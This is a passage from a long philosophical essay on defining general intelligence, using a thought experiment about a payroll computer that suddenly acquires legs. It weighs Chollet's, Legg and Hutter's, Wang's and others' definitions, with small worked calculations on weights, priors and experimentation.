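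A commenter replied to this suggestion that the challenge is combining algorithms from different areas, and asked how a program for social conversation should exchange information with one that predicts the stock market, and how anyone could automate the building of such connections. Another commenter gave the example of a voyage like Columbus's, whose leader must divide his time between seeking money from royalty, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Likewise, the computer must decide how much of its battery to use for learning to walk and how much for payroll, and a program specialized in only one of these tasks would lack some of the knowledge needed to decide.

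The committee becomes general in Voss's sense if one member specialises in acquiring skills. When the legs appear and no other specialist recognises the signals, the dispatcher passes the signals to this member, which runs the trials and adds a specialist in walking. A commenter suggested that such a "skill acquisition module" might be the closest thing to a module for general intelligence. Whether a system has parts is therefore a poor guide to whether it is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that some apparently general models already send each query to a specialised subset of their weights.

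### A human brain in an octopus

All of these comparisons use people as their example of general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet denied in 2017 that human intelligence is general. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet imagined surgeons grafting a human baby's brain into the body of an octopus, and he expected it to fail to take control of the body and to die quickly. He lists what the human brain is set up to use from the start, such as hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes on a moving head, in a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2018).

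A brain that suddenly acquired an octopus's eight arms would face the same kind of problem as a computer that suddenly acquired legs. Built-in assumptions matter so much because there are too many possible commands to try them all. If each arm had six motors that could push forward, push backward or stay off, there would be 3^48, or about 8 × 10^22, possible commands at each moment. Testing the motors one at a time in each direction would take only 96 trials, but this works only if each motor has much the same effect whatever the others are doing. That isn't true of an octopus's arms, which have no bones or joints, so a bend near the base changes where every muscle further along will push. A brain that expected elbows might therefore start from a worse position than one with no expectations about its limbs.

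Even so, the baby's death would show that it ran out of time, not that it was unable to learn. An octopus has to find food and avoid predators, whereas the computer in the corner is limited only by its battery. Chollet's prediction is also untested, so evidence from animals and people whose bodies actually changed should count for more.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky emphasises the difference between people and chimpanzees. He describes a chimpanzee as a smaller brain running the previous generation of software, and argues that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in the power to shape the environment. Chimpanzees also have grasping hands and eyes on a moving head, so preconceptions about such a body cannot explain why only people build rockets. This answers part of Chollet's argument but does not refute his claim about the octopus,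 because a human brain might need a roughly human body to get started and still learn far more from there than a chimpanzee does.

Yudkowsky does not think that people are perfectly general. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though he considers calculus the easier problem in an objective sense. But he thinks it is still remarkable that people can learn so many more domains than chimpanzees can, even though every mind has limits.

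### The space of all possible problems

Goldfeder and colleagues call human generality an illusion. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, they conclude that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play much better than he does.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible functions.

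They are right about the fraction. A rule that turns 40 yes-or-no readings into a yes-or-no answer, and has no pattern, takes 2^40 bits to write down, or about 137 gigabytes. Each further reading doubles that. People, bees, beavers and any machine that anyone could build can learn at most a tiny share of such rules, so this limit does not help to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. Armstrong's doubts about people have the same weakness. He points out that people would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen, complicated Turing machine (an idealised computer), but a commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it.

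The problems a system meets are also not a random sample of all possible problems. The wiring of twelve motors, for example, takes only 41 bits to specify. A system that could learn any wiring, any gait and any payroll code could handle much of what a computer with legs would encounter, even though those tasks are a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

The Carlsen example concerns how well people perform, while generality is about how many things they can learn. Carlsen learned chess even though evolution did not prepare anyone for it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this kind of adaptation as the real achievement. They propose replacing artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A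 computer that taught itself to walk in an afternoon would do well on that measure, so their disagreement with Voss is partly about the word "general".

### What generality costs

The rest of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence is desirable. Voss concedes that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its makers had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy has less energy for each task as the number of tasks grows, and conclude that different systems should handle protein folding and laundry.

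How much a general system loses by not specializing depends on what the tasks share. Suppose ten tasks each take 10 units of training if separate systems learn them, which makes 100 units. If 6 of each task's 10 units teach something every task needs, such as predicting how objects move, one system can learn all ten in 6 + 10 × 4 = 46 units. The generalist saves nothing if the tasks share nothing, and it does worse than the specialists if learning one task disrupts another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that both sharing and disruption occur. Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the sharing, because they see that a ship differs from an anvil but not what their brains do in both cases.

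Armstrong used a simple model to argue for specialists. He scores social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get a system's power. A balanced system with scores of (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000. If the same effort could build (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000, or (100, 5, 5), with 2,500, builders should choose the last. Combining specialists might not help. If joining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain produced only (21, 21, 5), the power would be 2,205, less than either had alone.

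Armstrong assumed these figures only to show what a world without effective generalists could look like. A commenter objected that if specialists were so much more effective, evolution should have filled the world's niches with specialised intelligent species, but instead one species learned to specialise in thousands of occupations, including chemical engineering and programming. Armstrong replied that a small amount of understanding and planning may achieve a lot.

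His model also fixes the three scales in advance. If the legs add a fourth scale for walking, a system that cannot learn to walk scores 0 on it, and its power drops to 0. Multiplying the scores exaggerates the loss, but a specialist's advantage depends on the tasks staying the same. Armstrong's other argument is now dated. He noted in 2014 that the field had made great progress on narrow tasks and very little on general intelligence. In February 2026, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, described chatbots as more general than the standard examples of narrow AI, though arguably still much narrower than people.

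### Threshold or degree

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong post from the time when GPT-4 was new, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. If generality instead came in degrees, the difference between the payroll computer and a person might be only a long series of small steps. The post compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any computation, given enough memory, and that a machine lacks entirely if it falls even slightly short.

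On this view, a general intelligence needs a way to represent any environment and a planner that can immediately use any such representation. The author asks readers to imagine that they have forgotten noughts and crosses and are told the rules an hour before playing a machine that moves at random. Most people would win easily. They would see from the rules, for instance, that the centre square is valuable because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and a side square on two. The author thinks people work this out mainly by analysis, before playing even an imaginary game.

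General intelligence here means finding good guidelines "without needing a lot of trial-and-error". This is mostly compatible with Voss's emphasis on experiment, though the two seem to conflict. The rules of noughts and crosses contain everything a player needs, but the computer can't learn its own wiring from any set of rules. A general intelligence in this sense would still need a few trials to identify the motors. It could then derive most of a gait from mechanics, where a simpler learner would have to fall hundreds of times.

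The author sets a demanding standard for adapting. A language model told that an invented word stands for −1 can add 3 to it and get 2, but the author regards this as filling a slot in a ready-made template, and claimed that the models of the time did everything this way. By that standard, the table of motors and joints would prove little, because a programmer could have written the template "motor __ bends joint __" years before. Inventing a gait might prove more. But the author concedes that an outside observer could hardly tell a weak general intelligence from a very large collection of templates, so this distinction is of little use for sorting actual machines.

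Commenters disputed the threshold. One pointed out that Turing-completeness is a very low bar, which some extremely simple systems pass. If generality is like that, machines may have crossed the threshold decades ago, and all the interesting differences come after it. That commenter explained the gap between people and other animals by language and culture, which let people pool their knowledge and pass it on. The author replied that language is useful only to a mind that can plan with whatever new concepts it receives. The commenter didn't think this extra ability was needed to explain the gap. In another exchange under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a reader asked whether any people have generality, and the author said that nearly all of them do.

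A third commenter offered a model in which both sides could be partly right. The geometric series a + ar + ar² + … adds up to a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. We can read a as the skills that a system starts with and r as the number of further skills that each one makes possible:

| r | Total skills, if a = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

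On this reading, r can rise smoothly while the total rises slowly at first and then suddenly has no limit. An observer would see a jump even without a new kind of component. Nobody has measured anything like r for an animal or a machine, so the model shows only that a sharp change in what systems achieve is weak evidence of a sharp change inside them.

### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the assumption, shared by both sides of that dispute, that generality can be measured on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. There are a great many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to classify or weight them.

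The weights given to different skills can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 9 for walking, 2 for chess and 4 for translation, while system B scores 3, 9 and 5. If walking counts for 60 percent and the others for 20 percent each, A gets 6.6 and B gets 4.6. If chess counts for 60 percent instead, A gets 3.8 and B gets 7.0. Without a reason to prefer one set of weights, nobody can say which system is more intelligent overall.

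Some comparisons hold whatever weights are chosen, such as Jiang and colleagues' comparison of a system before and after it gains a skill and loses none. But how a system handles the legs is a poor basis for judging the system as a whole. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring a lack of general intelligence from a strange failure at one kind of task, since people also fail in strange ways, such as when optical illusions fool them. A machine that could learn languages, trades and sciences but never learned to control limbs might still be more general than most animals that walk.

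### The learning algorithm and what it has learned

The dispute about culture does not settle whether generality lies in a learning algorithm that works on almost anything or in the breadth of what a fairly ordinary algorithm has learned. The Moon landings fit both accounts. People who credit the algorithm point out that brains that evolved in Africa took people to the Moon. People who credit the learned content reply that good brains alone could not have done it, because the United States also needed engineers with years of experience with rockets.

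Twelve trials are enough for the six-motor legs only if the computer assumes that each motor acts separately. Otherwise it might have to try all 728 commands that switch on at least one motor. That assumption could be part of the algorithm, because a programmer wrote it in, or part of the content, because the computer learned it from records of a thousand other robots. Either way, the computer would behave identically on its first morning with legs. What a system learns in one situation can become its prior in the next, so the line between algorithm and content shifts as it learns.

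The difference matters when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the power supply is too weak to run certain pairs of motors at full strength, so that a hip and a knee each work alone but stall together. The twelve trials would not reveal this. A computer with a huge store of knowledge about other robots, but no way to test it, would keep sending commands that stall the motors. A computer that compared its results with its predictions could test the pairs. Testing all 15 pairs in four combinations of directions would take 60 more trials, or 72 in all, about a tenth of what the computer would need if it assumed nothing.

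## Can general intelligence be defined without circularity?

A computer that tests its motors in pairs when they stall seems more intelligent than one that goes on stalling them. But this impression can't prove that general intelligence requires experiment unless we define general intelligence without assuming that requirement.

The case of the legs suggests defining general intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in unforeseen situations. To apply this definition, an observer must know which acts are intelligent in a situation that nobody foresaw. The definition is circular if the observer identifies them as the acts that a generally intelligent system would choose. Suppose one computer tries its new legs at once, and another waits a week in case somebody provides instructions. An observer can't use the definition to rank them until somebody explains "acting intelligently" in other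 terms.

### Five ways back into the circle

The most obvious source of circularity is the word "intelligently". One solution is to define intelligent action separately for each domain. In chess it could mean winning games, and in payroll it could mean paying the right wages. Neither description mentions intelligence, and a system would be generally intelligent if it met the standard in many domains. However, there is no agreed standard for an unforeseen situation. Somebody has to decide whether a computer with legs should walk, save its battery or ask for help. If they decide by asking what would be intelligent, the definition is circular again.

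Definitions of intelligence often hide circularity in words such as "appropriate". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, including the ability to adapt "adequately" to new situations and doing what is "appropriate" for one's circumstances and goal. If "appropriately" means only "as an intelligent being would", the definition is circular. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which leaves abstract thinking to be defined. J. S. Albus avoided circularity by defining an appropriate action as one that raises the probability of success, and success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. For the computer that acquires legs, the ultimate goal might be a charged battery, which anyone can check with a voltmeter.

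Albus was right to refer to the *probability* of success, because an intelligent choice can still fail. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. After a few rounds, an intelligent player says "Yes" every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A player who misses the pattern might say "No" and survive. A definition based on success therefore has to average over many situations, and someone must decide which ones to include and how much each counts.

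The word "domain" can also make a definition circular. Tasks belong to one domain if skill at some helps with the rest, but how much it helps depends on the learner. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point. A program that searches through routes might switch between these tasks with only one changed sign. Route-finding is then one domain for the program and two for a person. If we define domains by what a general learner can learn, "a general learner can learn many domains" means only that it can learn what it can learn.

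Tests of intelligence raise a similar problem. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter think this is less facetious than it sounds, because if intelligence affects many kinds of performance, the test problems may be the most concrete way to describe it. But somebody has to choose the problems. Alfred Binet's test of 1905 had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and its results predicted how well children did at school. School results are a real check because they are independent of the test, but people accept them as a check on intelligence because they already believe that doing well at school takes intelligence.

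Chollet concludes that a "valid" measure of intelligence makes sense only relative to human values. A comparable standard for other species is hard to find. Legg and Hutter remark that if the standard were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They add that a computer with separate programs for number sequences, shapes and analogies could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless outside the test. If such a computer acquired legs, it might do nothing with them.

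Finally, a definition can include learning. Legg and Hutter quote W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity". These definitions aren't circular, because we can explain learning without mentioning intelligence, but using them to argue that general intelligence requires learning is circular. If "generally intelligent" means "able to learn", then the conclusion that a generally intelligent system must be able to learn is true only by definition, and the example of the computer that acquires legs only illustrates a choice about how to use the term.

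### A dilemma for the case of the legs

The conclusion that general intelligence requires learning is trivial if we define general intelligence by learning. If we instead define it by performance, such as reaching goals in many environments, the conclusion could be informative, but it needs evidence, because a system might reach those goals without learning.

The dilemma is less severe for the part of the conclusion about experiment. Dearborn's definition makes it trivial that a generally intelligent system can learn, but not that it can learn by *experiment*, because a computer that learned everything from manuals and teachers would satisfy the definition. Only a definition like Voss's, which includes learning from one's own experiments, makes the whole conclusion trivial.

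A defender could reply that a definition is good if it picks out something worth having. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* replies this way to researchers who reject its definition, arguing that even they would want machines with a flexible capacity to succeed at many problems. This is a good reason to study that capacity, but it doesn't show what a machine needs in order to have it.

The alternative is to choose a standard of performance that doesn't mention learning and then ask what a system needs to meet it. Edmonds and Gershenson do this with the Turing test in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012). They grant that engineers could "compile" everything a system has learned about human culture into a fixed program, which might pass a short test. But in a long test, the system must also learn about the conversation itself, because the judge can return to earlier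 topics. They compare the fixed program to a person who keeps old memories but can't form new ones, and who seems normal only at first.

This is a substantive argument that good performance requires learning, at least in the weak sense of keeping and using a record. But it doesn't show that the system must experiment, because the judge supplies the new information.

Edmonds and Gershenson also argue mathematically that learning can do something design can't. Suppose somebody numbers all computer programs and asks which of the first n eventually stop on each of the first n inputs. For every n, a finite table has the right answers, but no single program can produce the correct table for every n. A learner can start by marking every entry "never stops", run every program for more and more steps, and correct an entry whenever a program stops. Its table eventually becomes right, although nobody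 can tell when.

The learner has an advantage only because it can keep revising its answer forever. It is an ordinary program that an engineer could write in a few lines, so the result is weak evidence that designed systems lack something that learners have. But the result does show that running a program and watching what happens can settle a question that no general calculation can. Experiment plays a similar role in the case of the legs.

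### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter propose the best-known definition by performance. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and π is its policy, which may include random choices. E is the set of environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to μ, as in AIXI's prior. No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI.

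Suppose only three environments exist. One computer, the walker, has a stored walking program that works with the usual wiring. Another, the tester, has no walking program but tries its motors and uses the results. The tester loses some reward in the payroll environment because it tries unusual commands there too.

| Environment | K | Weight | Walker's reward | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
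| Payroll | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Legs, usual wiring | 5 | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Legs, reversed wiring | 6 | 0.015625 | 0 | 0.9 |

The walker's score is 0.125 × 1 + 0.03125 × 1 + 0.015625 × 0 ≈ 0.156. The tester's is 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.015625 × 0.9 ≈ 0.142. The walker scores higher, although it is helpless if the wires are reversed, because most of the weight is on environments for which it already has a program.

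The formula avoids most of the circularity. It replaces "intelligently" with expected reward and domains with individual environments. It needs no human test-takers to validate it, and it doesn't mention learning. Even a gigantic table of stored responses could get a high score, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent achieves its results.

They argue that learning nevertheless raises the score. One of their examples is an agent that records which action has earned the best rewards after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and acts at random the other 10 percent. They expect this simple experimenter to outrank Deep Blue, which plays chess superbly but misses trivial patterns everywhere else. However, in an environment that rewards only doing something different from last time, the agent can't learn to alternate, because its records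 don't include its previous action. A version that remembers two steps can learn to do this.

The agent in this formula has to act, and the legs argument depends on that. Legg and Hutter contrast their measure with the C-Test, which the researcher José Hernández-Orallo developed from related mathematics. In one of its questions, the test-taker has to give the next letter in the sequence a, d, g, j. The answer is m, which can be found without any experiment. If intelligence were defined only by such questions, the legs argument would fail, because a system that could never experiment might get full marks. Legg and Hutter object that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". That is plausible, but it means they chose a framework that allows experiments before asking whether intelligent agents perform them.

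### Who chooses the weights

The usual objection to the formula is that its weights depend on program length, which in turn depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. Suppose a different machine has convenient instructions for moving limbs but clumsy ones for arithmetic, so that the payroll environment takes 5 bits to describe and each of the two environments with legs takes 4. The weights become 0.03125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The walker now scores about 0.094 and the tester about 0.138, so their ranking has reversed, although neither computer has changed and no description has changed in length by more than 2 bits.

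This effect is limited because any reference machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes a description's length by at most the length of a translation program. The weights can still change by a constant factor, and in the toy case a factor of 4 was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change with the machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple. They also admit that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine. A badly chosen set of weights, such as the dogmatic prior, can keep an ideal agent from moving its legs.

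Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by appealing to Occam's razor, which also reintroduces some circularity. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people predict 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests count 10 as correct, and that people generally consider this way of reasoning intelligent. A judgement about what is intelligent thus helps to justify the weights that define intelligence. They have other reasons, including that infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, but any weights that shrink fast enough would solve that problem.

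Nobody can compute K exactly. Legg and Hutter defend their formula as a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check completely either. They suggest estimating Υ by generating programs at random, using each as an environment, and weighting the results by program length.

### Skill for the amount of information received

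Chollet, who also proposed the brain-in-an-octopus experiment, rejects measuring every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale. He objects to measuring skill alone because engineers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it huge amounts of training. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, non-champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

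He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. Leaving out the value of each task and the average over possible courses of training, the score for a task that the system learns well enough is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors measure how much of that program the system's starting state supplies. Experience measures how much relevant information the system receives that is still new to it. If a slow learner needs the same information again, it counts again, so experience can exceed 1. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of that program the starting state and the simplest program that would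 have been perfect during training together do not supply.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if positive", which gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer from the nearer one gets it right. The simplest program that fits past data can therefore lack information needed for future data.

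Suppose two computers learn to walk on carpet and then have to walk on tiles. Both start with 20 percent of the solution, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. The quick learner needs to receive the other 80 percent only once, while the slow learner needs to receive it three times. A third computer has the complete solution built in.

| Computer | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
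|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 2.6 ≈ 0.15 |
| Built-in walker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

All three can walk on tiles, and the built-in walker can from the first minute, but it gets no credit because its makers did the work. It follows trivially that an intelligent system must learn, but not that it must experiment, because Chollet's model of training covers teaching as well as active learning. A wiring diagram and twelve trials can supply the same 40.8 bits, and the formula counts relevant information the same way whatever its source.

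A computer might also get almost no credit for working out its wiring. If it later has to bend only one joint at a time, the table that fits the twelve trials is all it needs, so the generalisation difficulty is close to zero. Inventing a gait that still works on a new floor would count for more. This matches the intuition that recording twelve results is a modest achievement, even though acting well may depend on it.

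The formula averages over a scope, or set of tasks, and the choice of scope can reintroduce the problem with domains. Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks that it can learn to perform well enough. If we averaged each system's scores over its own scope, a system that learned a single game with a score of 0.4 would rank above one that learned a thousand games with an average score of 0.3. To compare their generality, we have to choose a common set of tasks.

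Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, and acknowledges that the value of any range of tasks is subjective. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and basketball would be correlated, and a fit person can do many things that evolution never prepared anyone for, but no amount of fitness would help on the surface of Venus. He gives up universality so that his measure covers a range of tasks researchers can specify. He judges his definition by its usefulness for research, and doesn't claim that it is the only true one.

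### Adapting with too little knowledge

Pei Wang's 1995 definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, makes intelligence the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Intelligence as adaptation*, a section of his *A General Theory of Intelligence*, explains what adapting means. An adaptive system uses experience to change how it relates problems to solutions, to better reach its goals, while an instinctive system always relates them in the same way.

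Wang suggests plotting problem-solving ability over time. Suppose a computer with a built-in program scores 80 out of 100 every day, while a learner starts at 10 and gains 5 points a day. Their scores are equal after 14 days, but the computer's line has a slope of 0 and the learner's has a slope of 5. The slope indicates intelligence, not the height. Slope and height usually go together in people because babies start with similar abilities, so a child who can do more at age ten has usually learned faster.

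The slope is a useful indicator only while the learner still has something to learn. A learner that has mastered an unchanging environment also has a flat line, and an observer would have to change something, such as the wiring, to distinguish it from a computer with a fixed program. Wang acknowledges that in stable or predictable surroundings an instinctive system is more efficient and adaptation can only make things worse.

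Wang's definition also requires less success than premise 1, which expects a system to usually reach its goal when it can do so safely. Under this definition, an intelligent system tries to adapt but may fail because its environment changes too quickly or too radically. A computer that used all its experience sensibly and still fell down the stairs could therefore be intelligent.

The phrase "insufficient knowledge" serves the same purpose as premise 2, since a system with all the relevant facts wouldn't need to adapt. Together with "adapt", it puts most of the legs argument into the definition, although the experience could still come from watching or from a teacher. Legg and Hutter object to the mention of limited resources. They argue that it is unnecessary if such limits are unavoidable, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny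 that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also note that nobody would call a rat more intelligent than a person for doing the same thinking with a smaller brain. Their objection doesn't affect the requirement of insufficient knowledge, which is the part that matters for the legs argument.

### No free lunch

All these definitions assume that one system can do better than another over a wide range of problems. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997, seem to rule this out. They show that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem has the same weight.

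Suppose, for example, that the computer has three commands, and each one either moves it towards the window or does nothing. There are 2³ = 8 possible worlds. Whatever order the computer chooses, its first command works in four of them. In two more, the first fails and the second works. In one, only the third works, and in the last, nothing does. The computer can't improve on this by choosing its second command based on the first result, because across all eight worlds, knowing whether one command works doesn't help it predict whether another will.

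Edmonds and Gershenson combine such theorems with the claim that intelligence necessarily involves learning, and conclude that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Any learning method needs assumptions about the problems it will be applied to, so for every method there are problems on which another, possibly simpler, method does better. Rats can be better than people at navigating mazes, but that does not make them smarter overall. On this view, different kinds of intelligence suit different goals and environments, and they cannot be ranked on a single scale.

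Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments equal weight. Chollet makes the same point about the real world, whose laws of physics make some problems far more common than others. But he also draws on the theorem to argue that people learn so efficiently because evolution gave them assumptions that suit their world, for instance that objects persist and move as connected wholes. He argues that these assumptions make human intelligence specialised.

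The reply defeats the sweeping conclusion and also answers Goldfeder and colleagues' point about the space of all possible functions. But it gives less support to any particular set of weights. Real environments may be far from uniform without following the rule 2^(−K), and nobody has shown that they follow it.

The theorems are also weaker evidence against experiment than they seem, because they compare methods by the new options they try and leave out the benefit of repeating a command that worked. Suppose the computer has ten moments and scores 1 point whenever its command moves it. If it sends the first command ten times without looking at the result, it averages 5 points over the eight worlds. If it tries the commands in turn and repeats the first one that works, it scores 10 in half of the worlds, 9 in a quarter, 8 in an eighth and 0 in the last eighth, which averages 8.25. Experiment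 helps here because each command's effect stays the same within each world. If the effects could change at every moment and all such histories were equally likely, every policy would average 5, and experiment would be useless.

### Generality without a mature theory

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality, and people are even further from defining generality than intelligence. The book loosely describes a more general system as one that predicts and steers successfully in a wider range of environments, but it gives no way to quantify the environments and challenges, which a formal definition would require. It mentions Legg and Hutter's formula only in a note, as a formal definition of universal intelligence.

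Their practical advice is to ask how much a system learns, not how much it knows. In their example, Alice learns her way around a new town by memorising the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. If the town has 20 places worth visiting, there are 20 × 19 = 380 journeys from one to another. Alice may be faster on the few she has memorised, but Beth can plan all of them. The example illustrates well why some learning is more general than other learning. It also separates learning from experiment, because Beth gets her flexibility from a map that somebody else made.

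A 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks takes nearly the opposite approach. In passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They conclude that, by reasonable standards, such artificial systems already exist. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite their superhuman arithmetic.

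That definition doesn't mention learning, and the commentary's replies to objections require little of it. The commentary answers the complaint that language models need far more data than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a year. It doesn't require a system to set its own goals, and its example of intelligence without initiative is the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers to whatever people ask. It doesn't require a body either, since people would call an alien that communicated by radio intelligent.

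The reply about the chess masters contradicts Chollet's definition, under which the faster learner is more intelligent. The reply is right about the masters' skill at chess, but in an unforeseen situation slow learning can lead to failure. If the battery lasts three days, a computer that learns to walk in one day reaches the window, while one that needs ten does not. In such situations, learning speed matters even if intelligence is defined only by performance.

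The word "almost" in the definition also leaves the case of the legs unsettled. Finding out what an unfamiliar device does by trying it is a cognitive task that people can do, but a system that couldn't do it might still manage almost all the others. If so, the system would be generally intelligent by the commentary's standard, and the conclusion about experiment would be false. The example of the oracle is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because an oracle that could answer *any* question accurately would already know which wire moved the left knee, which the computer has to discover.

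Some readers of the post objected to the definition itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin repeated Block's objection that a big enough lookup table could meet the standard without being intelligent. He added that we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they produce it much as we do. Similarly, shoppers stop trusting a quick look when they know that a shop sells convincing imitation fruit. This is a reason to be cautious about judging machines by their output, but it counts similarity to humans as part of the evidence, and so relies on people as the model case. Another reader, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence must include forming new goals in response to novel situations and pursuing them adaptively. That might exclude the oracle, but it would also bring adaptation back into the definition.

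### A score that only an experimenter could reach

A definition by performance leaves the legs argument with something to establish, and a small calculation shows what it would take. Suppose that the best possible reward in every environment is 1 and that somebody has chosen weights that add up to 1. Let q be the total weight of environments that come in matched pairs of equal weight. The two environments in a pair look identical until the system acts, but they need opposite commands, as with a knee that might be wired either way. A system that makes no use of the results of its actions can do no better than get one of each pair right, so its total score is at most

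1 − q/2.

If q is 0.3, the limit is 0.85. A system that experiments and loses a tenth of its reward in the paired environments to trials could score 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. So the ability to experiment is necessary if general intelligence requires a score of 0.9, but not if it requires only 0.8. This is the same difficulty as with "all" and "many" unforeseen situations, except that some situations now count for more than others.

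Legg and Hutter's measure has this form, but nobody can compute its weights exactly, and q could change with the reference machine. The *Nature* definition also leaves the conclusion open, which depends on how many human tasks require trials and how many exceptions "almost" allows. Chollet's and Wang's definitions already require learning, so only the need for experiment remains in question. A defender who adopts one of them would have to show that a learner that can only watch and be taught acquires far fewer skills, or acquires them far less efficiently, than one that can also try things for itself.

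## What happens when animals, people and robots get a changed body

Studies of changed bodies give some evidence of how much a learner gains by trying things for itself. Biologists have turned animals' eyes upside down, designers have given people an extra thumb, and roboticists have broken or cut off their machines' legs. Most of these learners were better prepared for their new bodies than the payroll computer was for its legs, though some had far more preparation than others.

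### Newts that strike in the wrong direction

In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated amphibians' eyes by 180 degrees. If a surgeon also cuts the optic nerve, the nerve grows back, but the newt then sees upside down, according to Scientific American's *The Eye and the Brain* (1956). When food appears above the newt, it strikes downwards.

The mistake comes from where the nerve fibres end. The image of a fly overhead falls on the bottom of the eye. After the operation, the tissue there is from the top of the eye, where it used to receive images of things below. Its fibres still run to the part of the midbrain that handles things below, because regrowing fibres return to their original places even when this makes the animal miss.

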